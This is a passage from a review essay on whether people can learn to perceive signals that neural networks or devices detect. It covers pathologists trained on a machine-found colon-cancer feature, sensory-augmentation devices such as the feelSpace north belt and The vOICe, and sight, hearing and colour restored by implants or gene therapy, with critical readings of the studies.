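People could learn to spot TAF in patches, with accuracies between 87.0% and 95.5%. But a patch is a small, preselected piece of tissue, while a pathologist has to search whole slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested this more realistic task in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of such tumours, studied example patches, discussed them, and compared their judgements on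 some practice cases. Each then examined all the slides of 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, using an ordinary microscope and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

They chose the same rating in 72% of cases. When the only question was whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since TAF wasn't widespread in most cases. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for pathologists judging an established warning sign, the spread of tumour cells into small vessels, on standard slides.

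The pathologists' ratings also predicted survival. After adjustment for the stage of the cancer, patients with TAF in several places or more had a hazard ratio of 1.55, which means that they were dying at a rate 55% higher than the others at any given time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 2.25. When the researchers analysed the ratings separately, all of the extra risk came from widespread TAF:

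| Rating | Hazard ratio compared with no TAF | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| Several places | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

This looks more like a threshold than the quantity-dependent link that L'Imperio and colleagues describe. Their main analysis of deaths from the cancer itself gave a hazard ratio of 1.86, which narrowly missed statistical significance. There were only 36 such deaths, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

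This is better evidence of useful learning than the retinal study provides. The pathologists worked with whole slides from a different country, and the outcomes were deaths, which they couldn't have known from the slides. But the study included only two pathologists, who had trained together, so it can't show how well others would learn. It also didn't compare their ratings with a computer's measurement of TAF on the same slides, so they may have learned a slightly different feature that predicts survival just as well.

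### Whether the tumour feature was ever machine-only

Five months after the paper that introduced TAF, *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021) proposed a very similar warning sign in colon cancer. The team, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had found it by examining tissue themselves. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, somewhere along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

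Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. The team, which included developers of both features, says the features arose independently. It checked the published TAF patches against the SARIFA definition.

| Patches from the original TAF study | Number | Share that met the SARIFA definition |
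|---|---|---|
| Most typical of TAF | 25 | 100% |
| All TAF patches | 175 | 66.9% |
| Patches without TAF | 125 | 0% |

SARIFA is therefore roughly a stricter version of TAF. In most of the mismatches, tumour cells came close to fat but didn't touch it. The team also examined 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public American collection and found TAF in 45 of them. Those 45 patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the rest, which suggests that direct contact is what matters. But there was a slight trend towards shorter survival, and with so few patients the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

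More evidence now supports the human version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from their cancer, based on 5,932 patients, and 1.53 for death from any cause, based on 4,545. Pathologists also agree well about SARIFA, with an average kappa of 0.80 among eight investigators in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025). All the studies in the combined analysis were retrospective, and two of its four authors had helped develop SARIFA, so an independent study that follows new patients would be valuable.

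TAF was machine-only for a few months at most, and perhaps never. It was outside H in early 2021 if H means what pathologists in general knew, because tumour cells beside fat were not an established sign of poor survival. But if H includes what any pathologist had noticed, the group in Augsburg may well have noticed the pattern first, since research usually begins long before it is published. In either case, people could have found it with a microscope. Of the four kinds of machine-only concept, TAF is closest to a visible regularity without a name.

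The independent discovery makes TAF more credible as a fact about tumours, because two very different methods found nearly the same thing. It also makes the case less informative about how far training can extend human perception. The computer's main contribution was to identify one group of patches out of 200 as worth pathologists' attention. The pathologists then had to learn to notice and rate something they could already see.

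### When nobody can point to the feature

Networks can also detect things in medical images that nobody has managed to teach people to see. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could tell a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99. Medical experts can't do this. Differences in body mass or disease didn't explain the networks' performance, and the information wasn't confined to one part of the body or to either coarse or fine detail. The researchers didn't isolate a feature that they could have taught to radiologists.

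An outline is little help if the information is spread across the whole image. The signal could consist of thousands of tiny clues that add up, like the faint differences in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures. It could also come partly from how hospitals take and process X-rays, in which case a person who learned it would be learning partly about equipment rather than bodies. People might still learn the feature from labeled images, even though nobody has isolated it.

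*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) falls between this case and the successes. The researchers trained networks to tell the sex of patients whose retinas diabetes had damaged. The best network reached an AUC of 0.75, and its heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women but the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers say the features behind this pattern remain unclear. A teacher could tell a student to look at the centre of the retina, but not what to look for there. This time the researchers didn't turn the maps into measurable hypotheses or try to train anyone.

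The retinal features and TAF were teachable because someone could point to part of the image and say what to look for. The vessels and the dark ring around the optic disc are visible in an ordinary photograph, and tumour cells beside fat are visible under an ordinary microscope. Training could also be so short because people already knew what branches, dark rings and clusters look like, so they didn't have to learn a new category from thousands of examples.

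The way researchers found these features made this outcome likely. Delavari and colleagues could only test differences they had noticed in the altered photographs and put into words. Wulczyn and colleagues relied on pathologists to describe what each group of patches had in common. Before training began, both methods had excluded anything that people couldn't see or describe. The successes are therefore weak evidence about whether people can learn the rest of what the networks had learned, which may be most of it. In the retinal study, trained people got 66% of pairs right, while the best network would get about 97%.

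People might learn some of the remaining features from labels alone, because this doesn't require anyone to know what the features are. The half-second mammogram study came closest to trying this, and its results were weak. Retinal photographs would allow a fairer test. One group could learn the five known features, while another practised for many hours with only labels, on photographs that the best network classifies easily. If the second group did better than the first on new photographs, even when the images appeared only briefly, its members would have learned to perceive something that nobody had been able to point out to them.

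## Giving adults a new sense through a wearable device

Practice with labelled pictures works only if the eye can detect the difference between them. When a signal lies outside the human senses, a device first has to turn it into something people can see, hear or feel. Sensory substitution uses one sense to convey what another normally supplies, such as sound to convey images, and mostly aims to help blind people. Sensory augmentation conveys a signal that no human sense supplies, such as the direction of magnetic north. In both cases, a sensor takes a measurement, a small computer turns it into touch or sound by a fixed rule, and the wearer learns what the patterns mean.

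### Pictures on the skin

In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch. Pins vibrated against the user's back, each representing one part of the image, so when the camera pointed at a circle, the user felt a circle. The later Tongue Display Unit does much the same with weak electrical pulses on the tongue.

*Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) reviewed fifty years of research on sensory substitution devices. Most users of the touch devices could walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two, and they began to locate objects and describe their shapes. Users took about eight hours to reach a reasonable level with the tongue display. They could tell from an object's growing size that it was coming closer, although the pattern on the skin is flat.

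People learn to use these devices quickly, partly because they already know how shapes they see correspond to shapes they feel. But skin picks up far less spatial detail than the eye, and nobody had shown that users could follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. Deroy and Auvray doubt that touch could ever replace sight for driving a car or playing basketball.

### Pictures as sound

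The vOICe turns each camera image into one second of sound. It sweeps across the image from left to right, so points further right are heard later. Higher points have a higher pitch, from 500 hertz at the bottom of the image to 5,000 at the top, and brighter points are louder. A bright dot halfway up the right-hand edge becomes a loud note of about 1,580 hertz at the end of the second, mostly in the right ear. Two dots, one above the other, become two notes played at once, and a line that slopes upwards becomes a rising tone.

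In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) gave 16 sighted adults three hours of training with The vOICe over two days. The trainees matched sounds to pictures, pointed at a black circle while blindfolded, and judged the angles of lines. Before and after training, they were tested on telling apart the sounds of four sloping lines. Their scores rose from 78.5% to 92.0%, but 16 people who had no training also improved between the tests, and the two groups' overall gains did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement on this test probably came from taking it twice.

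The EyeMusic also sweeps across a picture, but it represents height with notes from a five-note musical scale. In *Shape detection beyond the visual field using a visual-to-auditory sensory augmentation device*, Shvadron, Snir and colleagues (2023) used a version of it to extend sighted people's view to the space behind them. Fifteen adults trained for about an hour at home and 20 minutes in the laboratory, where they sat in a room lined with loudspeakers. Each picture extended all the way around them. They saw the front quarter on a screen for 2.5 seconds, then heard the rest over 7.5 seconds as a sound that circled the room.

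Participants identified which of four pictures they had just been shown 78.8% of the time for familiar shapes and 82.4% for new ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Their success with new shapes shows that they had learned the code and not just a list of sounds, though the visible quarter may have helped them rule out some options. Drawing the pictures was harder. People drew 58% of the shapes correctly when a picture consisted of separate, familiar shapes, but only 44% when it also contained a long shape that stretched around the room.

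A simpler code needs even less practice. *Backward spatial perception can be augmented* (Netzer, Heimler and colleagues, 2021) used a recorded voice that named an object. The pitch of the voice gave the object's height, and the timing gave its left–right position. After about ten minutes of training, 15 blindfolded adults could place objects on a three-by-three grid behind their backs as well as 15 others could on a grid in front of them. But the grid had only nine positions and the researchers had explained the code in advance, so people could have worked out each answer from it.

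### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt, developed at the University of Osnabrück, conveys the direction of north, which nobody senses, whereas the devices for blind users restore access to things that other people see. The belt contains an electronic compass and a ring of small vibrating elements, and only the element nearest to north vibrates. When the wearer faces north, she feels the vibration at her navel. If she turns right to face east, it moves to her left side, where north now is. The version in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) had 30 elements, so it indicated north in steps of 12 degrees.

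Nine adults wore this belt during their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day outdoors, exploring how the signal changed as they moved. Five controls without belts spent the same time outdoors, paying attention to how they navigated.

Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. The wearers reported that their surroundings seemed different, not that they felt a magnetic field. One wrote in the sixth week that "space is getting wider and deeper", because landmarks out of sight had become part of it. Another had begun to use the signal without being aware of it. A control participant could bring compass directions to mind only with deliberate effort.

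The wearers also rated statements each week, such as that they could judge more precisely how streets were related to one another. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.11 points a week, while the controls' ratings hardly changed. The difference is statistically significant but adds up to less than one point over the whole study. Expectation could account for part of it, because the researchers had chosen highly motivated people who were good at introspection, asked them every week whether anything had changed, and could not hide who had a belt. Giving the controls a belt that vibrated in directions unrelated to north would have made the comparison stricter.

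The brain measurements are less convincing than the reports. König and colleagues expected the wearers to spend more time in REM sleep, which earlier studies had linked to learning new skills. The wearers did so on the first night after training began, but the effect later disappeared. The researchers also expected one type of brain wave to become stronger during sleep, but it became weaker. They interpreted this as a sign of learning too, but it gives their theory little support, since they would have interpreted an increase the same way.

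Brain scans after the seven weeks showed less activity than before in areas that plan movement during a virtual navigation task. König and colleagues suggest that training had made the brain more efficient. However, this comparison combined the wearers with the controls, who had also worn a belt in the scanner, and the change did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups may have found the task easier the second time.

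In the study's behavioural test, participants followed a winding path 19 to 22 metres long while remembering numbers, then tried to walk straight back to the start. Training with the belt did not significantly improve their performance. But König and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which wearers improved on simpler paths, and *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* describes one in which blind people with long experience of the belt became better at pointing back to where they had started.

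### Finding the way in a virtual town

Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, suggest that the walking test covered too short a distance and included too few people. Over 20 metres, people can keep track of their position with their sense of balance alone, so a compass adds little. People also differ so much in their ability to navigate that nine wearers were too few to reveal a modest benefit.

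For their own study, the researchers had 27 people wear the belt for about nine hours a day over six weeks and actively train with it for over two hours a day. These people then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours in total, over five sessions, while the belt indicated the town's north. Another 26 people explored the town without a belt or any training. Both groups then took four tests.

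| Task | Advantage of the belt group (difference between medians) |
|---|---|
| Pointing north, with the belt switched off | Error 80° smaller |
| Pointing to other buildings | Error 10° smaller |
| Putting buildings back in their places | Direction 8° closer, distance 22 m closer, orientation 28° closer |
| Walking to a given building | 44 seconds faster |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had told the controls where north was, and someone who points at random has a median error of 90 degrees. It still shows that the belt users remembered the direction when the signal was gone. The other advantages are the first clear sign that the belt helps people learn the layout of a place, though Schmidt and colleagues class them all as small effects.

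These results are also less certain than the published statistics suggest. The statistical tests for pointing compared about 3,000 answers from each group as if each came from a different person, but 53 people gave all of them. A few naturally good navigators in one group could produce a difference that looks highly significant. Comparing one average score per person would have been safer.

Even if the benefit is real, it's unclear what caused it. Unlike the controls, the belt group had spent six weeks practising navigation. The belt was also switched on during every test except pointing north, so its users may have found buildings more easily because they had a working compass, whether or not they had gained a new sense. Testing untrained people with the belt in the virtual town would have shown how much the training contributed.

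More recent research has only partly addressed this. In *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* (Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues, 2021), eleven blind people wore the belt for seven weeks, but most of the evidence came from questionnaires, and only a small subgroup took walking tests. *Coding visuo-spatial information in a vibrotactile belt* (Feldmann, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Brown University, compared ways to convey the space ahead of a walker through vibrations. *Guiding locomotion with a vibrotactile belt* (Warren, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) continues this work for people with impaired vision. This belt provides information that normally comes from sight, so testing it can't show whether people can acquire a sense of north.

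A trial of the north belt by an independent group would be especially useful. According to feelSpace's *Cooperation and Research*, people who had taken part in the belt research founded a company in 2015 that now supplies belts to research institutions. One founder, Susan Wache, is also an author of the 2016 study.

### Hours, weeks and years

The studies differ enormously in how long people used the devices. The belt hours in this table are average daily use multiplied by the length of each study.

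| Device | Time with the device | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken names with pitch and timing | 10 minutes | 15 people locate objects behind them as well as 15 others do in front |
| Pictures on the skin | 1–2 hours | Most users walk around and avoid obstacles |
| EyeMusic, all-round version | About 1.5 hours | 15 people pick the right picture out of four about 80% of the time |
| The vOICe | 3 hours | 16 people tell four line sounds apart 92% of the time, but controls improve too |
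| Tongue display | About 8 hours | Reasonable general performance |
| feelSpace belt | 6 weeks (about 390 hours) | 27 people learn a virtual town somewhat better than controls |
| feelSpace belt | 7 weeks (about 510 hours) | Eight of nine people report a new sense of space, with no clear gain in walking back to a starting point |
| The vOICe | Several years of daily use | Late-blind users still notice changes in what they experience |

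People can learn to use a code within minutes or hours if the task has few alternatives and they know what the signals stand for. Changes in how the world seems to them take weeks to appear, and may be due to expectation. The belt wearers' ratings were still rising when the study ended.

*Neuroplastic Reorganization Induced by Sensory Augmentation for Self-Localization During Locomotion* (Sakai, Ueda and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 14 adults practised in a driving simulator for an hour a day on eight days. Some could not see the near part of the road, but heard a noise that grew louder in the left ear as the car drifted left and in the right ear as it drifted right. They learned more slowly than the people who drove normally, but ended up keeping a slightly steadier position in the lane. What people learn from this kind of training may fade.

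The day after training, the noise activated brain areas involved in touch and body position as well as hearing. A month later, Sakai and colleagues could no longer detect this change. They didn't retest the driving, so the skill may have outlasted the change in brain activity. They also tested so few people that they could have missed a weaker change that lasted.

### Perceiving or decoding

Someone who uses The vOICe might work out that a rising tone means a rising line, or she might simply notice the line. Some users have described the second kind of experience. G. Guarniero, a philosophy student who trained with Bach-y-Rita's device, wrote that he soon stopped feeling the vibrations on his back. He described objects as having a top and a bottom, a left and a right, but no depth. Philosophers have often cited his account as evidence that people can see with their skin. Deroy and Auvray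 point out that it is one person's report, and that he was not a naive participant.

They propose that using such a device is more like reading. A child who learns to read already knows many words from speech. She learns to recognise those words from marks on paper, and with practice this becomes so automatic that she no longer notices the shapes of the letters, though she still doesn't hear the words. Similarly, users of The vOICe learn a second way to recognise objects and shapes they already know. They can recognise a right angle by ear because they already know what one is.

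Several findings fit this account. Researchers usually explain the code to users, which nobody has to do for ordinary sight. Users identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a category they have trained on, which suggests that they rely on their knowledge of objects as well as on similarities between the sounds. They are also slower and less accurate than people using sight, touch or hearing normally. Some of the EyeMusic participants described decoding the sounds. Seven of the 15 traced the shapes in the air with a finger, and some replayed the melody in their heads before answering.

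Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues looked for a more automatic effect. People identified sloping lines by their sounds while a line they were supposed to ignore appeared on a screen. Before training with The vOICe, it made no difference whether this line matched the sound. Afterwards, people were right 92.7% of the time when it matched and 87.5% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that trained people automatically process the sounds in a way that shares something with vision.

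This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The controls showed no such interference, but a direct test of whether the two groups differed narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment was also modelled on the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't stop themselves from reading. Such interference shows that a skill has become automatic, which is what Deroy and Auvray would expect of fluent reading.

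The trainees' descriptions are also inconclusive. After training, they rated their experience 3.9 out of 5 for how visual it was, but they had already rated it 3.4 before training, just after a task with lines on a screen. They rated it as strongly auditory throughout.

Schumann and O'Regan (*Sensory augmentation*, 2017) argue that people can truly perceive a new signal if it imitates a signal their senses already handle. Their device plays the sound of a waterfall through headphones that track the head's direction. It filters the sound as the head and ears would filter a real sound from the north, so the waterfall seems to stay in place when the listener turns. They criticise the feelSpace belt because vibrations at the waist resemble nothing in nature, and because the belt turns with the waist while the eyes, ears and organs of balance turn with the head.

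To test the device, they put blindfolded people on a motorised chair and secretly changed how far the waterfall moved. For some, a real half-turn sounded like a quarter-turn, and for others like a full turn. With the waterfall switched off, the participants then set a pointer to show how far they thought they had turned. In the second of two experiments, 15 people trained for 25 minutes under each condition, on separate days.

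| Training | Increase in estimate for every extra 100° of real turning: before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall moved half as far as it should | 115° | 74° |
| Waterfall moved twice as far as it should | 87° | 114° |

Most of the change remained when people returned for their second session, typically five days later. Schumann and O'Regan conclude that the sound had changed how turning felt, since nobody could decode a signal that was switched off. But people had spent 25 minutes learning that a certain amount of turning counted as, say, a quarter-turn, and they may have kept judging by that standard even if the turn felt the same as before.

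Even on Schumann and O'Regan's interpretation, the experiment altered the existing sense of balance. It doesn't show that anyone perceived north as such, and any sound that seemed to stay in one place might have had the same effect. The experiment still has practical value, because people could use the waterfall sound almost at once, without learning an arbitrary code. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?*, followed a similar idea with a device that conveys north through a wind-like sound, and developed tests for whether people use it automatically.

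The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If perceiving means recognising something at once, a fluent reader perceives words, whatever the experience is like. But the reading account discouragingly implies that a device gives users a second route to things they already know. Deroy and Auvray knew of no study that had tested users on things entirely unlike anything they already knew, which would matter for a device that conveyed a model's activations. The north belt comes closest to such a test, but everyone already understands what a direction is, so only the signal is new.

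### Combining a new signal with an old one

Cue integration provides a sharper test, because a formula predicts how precise a blended estimate should be. Suppose a blindfolded woman on a turning chair estimates how far she has turned. Her sense of balance gives one estimate, with a typical error σ₁, and a vibrating belt gives another, with a typical error σ₂. If she gives balance a weight w and the belt the remaining weight, and the errors are independent, the variance (the square of the typical error) of her combined estimate is:

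σ² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest when w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). Putting that value back into the formula gives the variance of the optimal combination:

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the typical error is 20 degrees for balance and 10 for the belt, the best weight for balance is 100 / 500, or 0.2. The combined variance is then 400 × 100 / 500 = 80, for a typical error of 8.9 degrees. If the wearer instead switched between the two, relying on balance for 20% of turns and the belt for the rest, the variance would be 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 100 = 160.

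| Strategy | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Balance only | 20° |
| Belt only | 10° |
| Switching between them | 12.6° |
| Optimal combination | 8.9° |

Switching is worse than relying on the belt alone, so the two strategies should produce clearly different results. *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation* (Goeke, Planera and colleagues, 2016) compared them in 23 adults with no belt training. The participants sat blindfolded on a rotating platform and judged which of two turns was larger. In some blocks they felt only the rotation, in others only a vibration that moved around the waist, and in others both.

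Goeke and colleagues used each person's precision with each signal alone to predict their precision with both together. They scored each prediction with a measure that is close to 1 when the errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the data. Optimal combination scored 4.34 and switching scored 1.67, so people did not seem to be combining the signals. But a model in which each person used only one signal did about as well, at 1.64. The best score, 1.09, came from a version of switching in which questionnaire answers determined how often each person used each signal. People seem to have followed the signal they trusted, which wasn't always the more precise one.

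Young children also tend to switch between cues that adults combine, even when both cues are natural, so Goeke's participants may have been at an early stage of learning. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments with adults who did get training, for example with a new sound that indicated where an object was. They quickly learned to combine the new signal with what they saw, and their judgements became more precise. When one signal became less reliable, they gave it less weight. However, their precision often fell short of the optimum that people reach with familiar senses.

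Trained adults could also still keep the two signals apart. People sometimes can't help blending very familiar signals, even when they would do better to treat them separately. Nardini and colleagues found no sign of this with newly learned signals in the experiments they reviewed. By this measure, trained adults do more than switch between signals, but the new one doesn't yet behave like a natural sense.

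Nardini and colleagues recommend combining such tests with brain scans and detailed interviews. Scans can show whether the brain combines the two signals into one estimate in areas that process the basic senses, or only in areas involved in decisions. So far they have published brain maps from only one person, to demonstrate the method. In early interviews, people who saw one signal and heard another at once often felt that they attended to one and then the other. After training, the two could merge into one experience. Nardini and colleagues predict that longer and better training will make new signals behave more like familiar ones, although adult brains reorganise far less readily than infant brains.

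## Restored senses and the limits of adult brain plasticity

Wearable devices send a new signal through a sense that already works. Surgeons and geneticists can change what the sense organ or nerve delivers, so that the brain receives input it has never had, or hasn't had for decades. How well the brain can use this input depends partly on the age at which it arrives. A sensitive period is a stage of early life in which the brain needs certain input to develop an ability fully. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel kept one eye of young kittens closed for a few months. After the eye was reopened, the kittens remained almost blind in it, although the eye was healthy. Closing an eye did not cause this blindness in adult cats.

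According to the usual explanation, which Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe in *Against cortical reorganisation*, young brain circuits change easily because the mechanisms that later stabilise them, such as inhibitory connections, have not matured. If every ability depended on early input in this way, adults would have little hope of perceiving anything truly new.

### Hearing through electrodes

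A cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and sends each band to one of about 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. A healthy inner ear uses about 3,500 sensory cells for this, so the implant's signal is crude and unfamiliar. Adults who lost their hearing late often say that voices sound robotic or like beeps at first, but become more natural over weeks and months.

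Holden, Finley and colleagues (2013) followed 114 adults with cochlear implants in *Factors Affecting Open-Set Word Recognition in Adults with Cochlear Implants*. Participants had to repeat single words without a list to choose from. They eventually got about 60% right on average, with individual scores from about 3% to nearly 90%, and most of the improvement came in the first six months or so. They already knew what speech sounds like but had to learn which of the implant's new patterns stood for which familiar sounds.

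Adults who have been deaf since birth notice sounds as soon as their cochlear implant is switched on, but usually understand much less speech. Zwolan, Kileny and Telian (1996) found little improvement on speech tests among 12 adults who had become deaf before learning to speak, though most used their implants daily and were satisfied with them. Results have since improved, especially for people who grew up with hearing aids and spoken language.

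The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age on the brain, since someone who has always been deaf may also have to learn spoken language. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) measured how quickly the brains of 104 children born deaf responded to sound through an implant. The timing was normal in most children who got implants before the age of three and a half, and late in most who got them after seven. This response doesn't require knowing any words, so the difference suggests a sensitive period in hearing itself.

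### Sight after years of blindness

Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, treats children in India who have been blind since birth or early infancy, mostly because of cataracts. It has also allowed researchers to test a philosophical question that William Molyneux asked in 1688, which was whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight alone on first seeing them.

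Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested a version of this question with five patients aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery. Each patient felt or saw a toy block, then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when both steps used touch and 92% when both used sight, but only 58% when they had felt the first block and had to pick it out by sight. The patients could see the shapes immediately, but didn't know which ones matched the shapes they had felt. The ability to match them developed quickly with experience, in one case within five days.

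Some visual abilities need even less experience. Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015) found that nine newly sighted children were immediately susceptible to two classic illusions in which equal lines look unequal. Learning to divide a scene into objects takes much longer. Early on, patients tend to see an overlap or a shadow as a separate object, and they do better when objects move. Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) found that patients got better at separating objects over many months.

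Other abilities never came back for MM, who lost his sight at three and a half and regained it in one eye through surgery at 43 (Fine et al., 2003). He could see colours, motion and simple shapes, but had great difficulty recognising faces and everyday objects. A still drawing of a transparent cube looked to him like a square with extra lines. He saw a cube when the drawing rotated, so blurred vision can't fully explain his trouble. Huber and colleagues (2015) found that he still had serious problems with faces and objects more than ten years after the operation. He had seen normally for more than three years as a child, so a few years of early vision are apparently not always enough for these abilities to return.

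MM is a single case, and the Prakash patients were children and teenagers. Still, a decade of seeing faces every day did not make MM good at recognising them, so practice alone doesn't guarantee the effortless recognition that counts as perceiving.

### Colours that were never there before

Colour vision depends on cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina. Most people have three types, S, M and L, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. The brain works out colour by comparing the signals from different types. Male squirrel monkeys have only two types, so they confuse certain blue-greens and red-violets with grey, much as red–green colour-blind people do.

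In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues gave two colour-blind adult monkeys a third cone pigment. They first tested the monkeys' colour vision for more than a year. To earn juice, a monkey had to touch a patch of coloured dots hidden in one of three places among grey dots of varying size and brightness. Throughout this period, both monkeys always failed with the two hues they confused with grey. The researchers then injected a virus carrying the gene for the human L pigment behind each retina. An estimated 15–36% of M cones began producing the L pigment alongside their own.

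About 20 weeks later, both monkeys began to pick out the colours they had missed. They could also tell blue-green from red-violet, and they saw all the in-between hues that would have been invisible if their colour blindness had only shifted to another form. They needed more saturated colours than a female with natural three-colour vision, with thresholds of about 0.08 on the researchers' scale, compared with less than 0.03 for her. The improvement lasted throughout the more than two years that the researchers had followed them.

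Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' brains did not need rewiring, because the ability appeared at about the same time as large amounts of the pigment. They suggest that an existing circuit, which compares S with M cones to tell blue from yellow, now received two versions of the M signal and so produced two distinct comparisons. The timing fits this conclusion but doesn't rule out some learning. Pigment builds up gradually over months, and the monkeys practised every day, so a few weeks of learning could have gone unnoticed during that time. It is also unknown what the new colours look like to the monkeys.

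In people with achromatopsia, the cones have not worked since birth, so they see a blurry, grey world with their rods, the cells that other people use mainly in dim light. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) tested four patients who had received gene therapy in one eye. Standard colour tests showed no effect, but the patients kept saying that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different. In tests designed around these descriptions, they could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye but not with the untreated one.

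They don't seem to see red as other people do. According to Eyes On Eyecare (2023), they said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane" from the background. McKyton told Drug Discovery News that one of them had described it to her as like a different dimension. This may be the closest thing to a report of a new kind of visual experience in someone who could not have had it before.

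The experience was weak, however. People with normal colour vision find a red dot among grey ones immediately, no matter how many grey dots there are. McKyton's patients could detect the colour, but it didn't stand out to them. They took a long time to find the coloured item, and longer when there were more items. By the grades used earlier, this is closer to deliberate recognition than to perceiving.

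Medical Xpress (2023) reports that patients tested one to three years after treatment showed little sign of their brains adapting to process colour. The brain may not be the only obstacle. Sheep with the same disease regained full colour vision after gene therapy, and Eyes On Eyecare notes that their rods are inactive in daylight, whereas the patients' rods remain active and may interfere with the new cone signals.

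The review *Gene Therapy for Color Blindness* (2017) concluded from animal research that achromatopsia would need treatment early in childhood. Results in older children are mixed. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, two of four patients aged 10 to 15 showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex, arranged in an orderly map of the visual field, and their cone vision also improved. The other two did not show such evidence. A study of four patients can't separate the effect of age from differences in how well the treatment worked in the eye.

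### A colour outside the natural range

Ordinary light can't stimulate M cones alone, because every wavelength they respond to also affects L or S cones. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) got around this by aiming a laser at individual cones. They mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second to the chosen cones. Participants saw a coloured square about twice as wide as the full moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking. The researchers call the colour "olo".

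Five people made 222 colour matches with this system. Everyone had to add white light to olo to match it with the purest natural teal, so olo was more saturated than any natural colour of that hue. They rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the matching laser light. However, the researchers estimated that only a third of the light the cones absorbed went to the intended cells. In control trials mixed in at random, the doses landed two cones away from their targets, and people saw only the laser's ordinary colour.

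People seem to have seen olo immediately, since it appeared and disappeared as the laser's aim changed. They could also use it straight away, for example to judge the tilt of a red line on an olo background. But they called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". Although their brains had never received this combination of signals, they saw it as a more extreme version of familiar colours. Olo is new in the way that a sound louder than any heard before would be new. The monkeys gained more, because they began to see differences along a dimension where they had previously seen none.

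The colour studies suggest that whether the brain already has a circuit that can use a signal matters more than how new the signal is. People's brains already compared signals from M cones with those from other cones, and the monkeys' brains already made a comparison that the new pigment could split in two. The achromatopsia patients' brains had never compared signals from different cones, and years after treatment the patients had only a faint sense of colour.

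### Measuring the brain's repertoire

None of these studies recorded which patterns of brain activity the learner could produce beforehand. Researchers can do this with a brain–computer interface, which turns the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movements. They choose the rule that links the two, so they know exactly which patterns will produce each movement.

If a third cell drives two neurons, A and B, so that they always fire at the same rate, every pattern they produce falls on a diagonal line on a graph of A's rate against B's. That line is the pair's whole repertoire, whereas two independent neurons could reach any point on the graph. The table shows how fast the cursor moves to the right under three possible rules.

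| Firing rates (A, B) | Familiar rule: A + B − 40 | New rule inside the repertoire: 40 − A − B | New rule outside it: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| (20, 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (30, 30) | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| (30, 10), never produced | 0 | 0 | 20 |

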